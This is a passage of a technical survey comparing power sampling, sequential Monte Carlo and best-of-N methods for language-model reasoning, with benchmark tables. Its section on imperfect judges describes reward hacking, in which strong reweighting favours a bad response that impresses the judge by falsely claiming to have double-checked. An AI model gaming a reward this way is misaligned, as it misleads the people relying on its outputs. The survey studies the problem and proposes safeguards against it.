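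*Power-SMC* (February 2026) replaced the Metropolis–Hastings rewriting with sequential Monte Carlo. Using Qwen2.5-7B and 64 particles, it solved 71.5 per cent of MATH500 and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation. Metropolis–Hastings solved 70.6 per cent and took 28 times as long as ordinary generation. Across four models and four benchmarks, Power-SMC had the highest accuracy of the methods that need no training in 13 of 16 cases. In all six comparisons, it also beat a version of best-of-64 that returns the response with the highest probability under the base model, which solved 67.0 per cent of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B.

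### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that none of these samplers comes close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. For the particle method, they mainly measured the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the particles' weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 64 particles, it is 64 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single particle has all the weight.

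At α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end of generation, the 64 particles shared only six distinct prefixes. *Power-SMC* reports a milder effect, with about 14 of 64 particles leaving descendants after a resampling.

Small differences between particles' weights accumulate quickly. When the particles use low-temperature proposals, each token multiplies a particle's weight by a factor that depends on how spread out the next-token distribution is, as measured by its Rényi entropy. Suppose this entropy is on average 0.02 higher along one prefix than along another. At α = 4, the first prefix's weight shrinks relative to the second's by a factor of e^(3 × 0.02 × 64), or about 47, over 64 tokens. *Power-SMC* slows this down by raising α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Without the gradual increase, accuracy on MATH500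 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 76.2 to 74.0 per cent.

Talwar and colleagues found related problems in the other samplers. In Metropolis–Hastings, the log probabilities of two alternative blocks of text can differ by tens. If the log acceptance ratio is −20, the sampler accepts about two proposals in a billion. It therefore accepts improvements and rejects nearly everything else, and its behaviour hardly depends on α. As the critique describes it, the method of Ji and colleagues looks ahead by averaging over sampled continuations, but their probabilities differ so much that the single best continuation dominates the average.

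If the samplers are in effect searching for probable text, a plain search should do about as well. To test this, Talwar and colleagues generated 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four with the highest probability and copied them. This procedure uses no importance weights and is not designed to sample from the power distribution. They also ran ordinary best-of-16, choosing the finished response with the highest average log-probability per token.

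| MATH500, per cent solved | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC sampler | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the best four every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Model fine-tuned towards the target | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Repeated selection recovers at least 80 per cent of the sampler's lead over low temperature on all three models, while ordinary best-of-16 recovers only about half of it on two of them. Selecting during generation therefore seems to be what matters, and it is an overstatement to say that simple best-of-N largely recreates the gains. This result is consistent with the best-of-64 comparison in *Power-SMC*.

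Similar accuracy does not show whether two methods sample from similar distributions. At α = 4 the power distribution itself strongly favours probable text, so a faithful sampler and a search could well solve the same problems. The weights and the shared prefixes are the evidence that the samplers miss the target. The selection experiment shows that most of the accuracy does not depend on sampling from the target accurately.

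Gains were small on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The Power-SMC sampler scored within 1.4 points of low-temperature sampling on every model, and repeated selection scored 1.7 to 2.9 points below low-temperature sampling.

### Whether the power distribution is a good target

Talwar and colleagues trained a model to imitate the power distribution, to separate the quality of the target from the failures of the samplers. They used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the base model's log-probability as the reward. The trained model started out sampling at temperature 1/α, so it only had to learn what low temperature leaves out, which depends on future tokens.

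The training loss equals the KL divergence of the trained model from the target, minus log Z. Because Z is unknown, a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how close it is. In a comparison on a single MATH500 problem, the trained model's samples became more probable under the base model as α rose, as they should, whereas the Power-SMC samples stayed in one narrow band. The trained model probably approximates the target better than the samplers do.

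With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was the best method on both benchmarks, scoring 41.0 per cent on GPQA against 35.1 per cent for low temperature. With Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than the Power-SMC sampler on MATH500. According to the accompanying discussion, best-of-N also beats the trained model on GPQA, but in the paper's table the trained model is ahead in both cases where training succeeded.

With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed into very short answers. The target itself encourages this, because every additional token lowers the probability of a response. A 200-token solution with an average token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the model could write a million equally probable solutions like this, and a bare answer without reasoning had a probability of 10⁻⁶, the long solutions together would be about 700 times as likely as the bare answer under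 the base model. At α = 4, the bare answer would be about four million times as likely as all the long solutions together.

Here a more faithful sampler gives worse responses. Talwar and colleagues point out that the particle and selection methods avoid the collapse because they do not converge. They also suggest that a model needs a strong tendency to write answers of reasonable length before sharpening is safe, and that training on conversations gives instruct models this tendency.

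### More difficult problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on AIME, again with α = 4. They ran ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and let every method write up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model and year of the problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
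|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

Only one row shows a gain over ordinary sampling, from 9.58 to 13.75 per cent. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is 33 correct answers instead of 23. Greedy decoding got almost the same result in a single pass. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both solved 10.00 per cent.

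Long solutions seem to be part of the difficulty. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 per cent under ordinary sampling to 22.4 per cent under power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Power sampling may favour repetition because a model continues a repeated phrase with near certainty, so even a long repetition loses little probability.

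On MATH500, power sampling improved scores by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, much less than the gains of 11 to 25 points over the base model in Karan and Du's experiments. The experiments used different models and different baselines. The smaller gains were measured against sampling at temperature 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of sharpening.

A further experiment suggests that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the base model. Zhang and colleagues generated text with Qwen3-4B-Base but used the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. The substitutions changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 18.44 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.32 per cent. Using the base model's most probable token at such places, after the same first word, gave 14.74 per cent. If the better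 choices are often tokens that are less probable under the base model, a target built only from that model's probabilities will tend to miss them.

### When the judge is wrong

A learned reward brings a different danger, because the target then contains whatever the reward model overrates. Write the learned reward as r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. The potential is then

exp((r + e)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(e/β)

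The target is therefore the correct target, reweighted again by the judge's errors. As β shrinks, the reweighting by the correct score and the reweighting by the errors both get stronger.

Suppose that, in the toy model, one response in a thousand is bad but impresses the judge, perhaps by claiming to have checked its result twice. The judge gives such a response a reward of 2, while good endings get 1 and other bad endings get 0. Good endings still have probability 0.26 under the base model.

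| β | Good endings under the target | Overrated response under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.5% |
| 0.455 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Moderate reweighting helps, because good endings are common and the judge's mistake is rare. Strong reweighting puts most of the target's probability on the response the judge overrates. This is reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high measured reward without being any better. Inaccurate samplers then have an accidental advantage, because they can return the overrated response less often. At β = 0.1, a perfect sampler would return it almost every time, but importance resampling with 16 draws from the base model still couldn't return it more than 1.6 per cent of the time, because only 1.6 per cent of batches contain it.

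Best-of-N shows the same rise and fall as N grows. In this example, the share of good endings in its output is 70 per cent at N = 4, peaks at 98 per cent at N = 19, then falls to 90 per cent at N = 100 and 37 per cent at N = 1,000.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse how much this matters if one can choose N. They measure quality by the win rate, the chance that the returned response is truly better than a fresh one from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the judge's error by how often it misranks a random pair of base-model responses, with half a mistake counted when it declares a false tie or misses a real one.

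They prove that best-of-N with a suitable N is essentially optimal for the win rate. No other method that only draws responses from the base model and scores them can guarantee a substantially better result from the same information. Best-of-N performs well partly because it can make a response at most N times as probable as it was under the base model (see the earlier section on whole-response methods). If overrated responses have a total probability of 0.1 per cent under the base model, best-of-19 returns one at most 1.9 per cent of the time.

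An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues was less favourable to best-of-N. It measured the judge's error by the squared difference between learned and true rewards, and the quality of responses by their average true reward. Under these assumptions, best-of-N is suboptimal, and a more complicated method with a chi-squared penalty does better. Sriraman and Block object that multiplying all learned rewards by ten would change the squared error but not which response best-of-N selects. They add that reward models are usually trained on comparisons, so a true numerical reward may not exist. In experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples. The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they use different measures of success.

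The optimality result depends on choosing N well, and a large N still leads to reward hacking. The judge's average error is a poor predictor of this problem. In the toy example, the pairwise error is only about 0.0013, yet best-of-1,000 returns the overrated response 63 per cent of the time. Finding a good N requires an independent check of true quality, such as human comparisons of the returned responses.

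Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises an output distribution only if it makes some response more than M times as probable as it was under the base model. With M = 10, a distribution that incurs no penalty could produce the overrated response at most 1 per cent of the time, no matter how many responses the program had drawn. They prove that their variant keeps the optimal win rate when M suits the task, and that its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as N grows.

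If a checker only accepts or rejects responses and is always right, more draws can only help best-of-N. If it is sometimes wrong, stronger reweighting does not amplify its errors, because all accepted responses have the same potential. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability 0.01 and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability 0.001. Under the hard target, about 9 per cent of programs are wrong. When best-of-N finds a program that passes, it returns a wrong one at the same rate, for any N.

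An imperfect checker is least reliable on difficult prompts. If the model writes a correct program with probability 0.0001, and the chance of a wrong program that passes is still 0.001, 91 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong. A developer can fix this only by improving the tests, because a better sampler would produce the same 91 per cent.

### Where the distribution itself matters

Accuracy in one attempt does not measure how varied the responses are. Suppose a user of the toy model draws five responses because only approach A meets a requirement that the judge's score does not account for. Under the hard target, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of the five begins with A. With the exaggerated estimates from the first table of this section, which led to more successful choices of the first token, the chance is only 21 per cent.

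Researchers measure this kind of variety by pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. In Karan and Du's MATH500 experiments, power sampling scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning for every k above 1. *Power-SMC* reports about 98 per cent for its sampler at k = 16, compared with about 90 per cent after reinforcement learning. Talwar and colleagues measured a much lower pass@k for the same sampler, but they counted the particles of a single run, which share most of their text, instead of independent runs.

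Power sampling compares less favourably with ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500. Power sampling solved 400 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, while ordinary sampling solved ten that power sampling missed. Talwar and colleagues found that the model they had fine-tuned with α = 1.5 had a higher pass@k than the model they started from when k was large, but that pass@k declined as α increased. A target with a large α has little variety, so even faithful samples from it will tend to be similar. The right amount of sharpening therefore depends on how many responses the user will look at.

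Faithful sampling is necessary when the goal is to measure how often different kinds of response occur. In red-teaming, for example, a developer might want to know which kinds of harmful reply a model writes most often, to deal with those first. This requires samples from the base model's distribution conditioned on the reply being harmful, because a search that finds some harmful replies does not show how common each kind is. In the toy model, 31 per cent of the successful responses use approach A, but an estimate from masking would be 80 per cent. The same applies to the varied test cases and probabilistic queries mentioned earlier.

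A small total variation distance is especially valuable here because it limits the error in the share of responses with any given property, including properties nobody thought of in advance. Golowich and colleagues ask for a weaker measure that still captures usefulness, since the exact wording of a mathematical solution rarely matters. Defining such a measure would require specifying which differences between responses matter.

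If a sampler does not reach the target, importance weights can still correct the estimated shares, but uneven weights make the estimates noisy. An estimate of the 31 per cent share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the effective sample size is 64, and about 16 points when it is 8.
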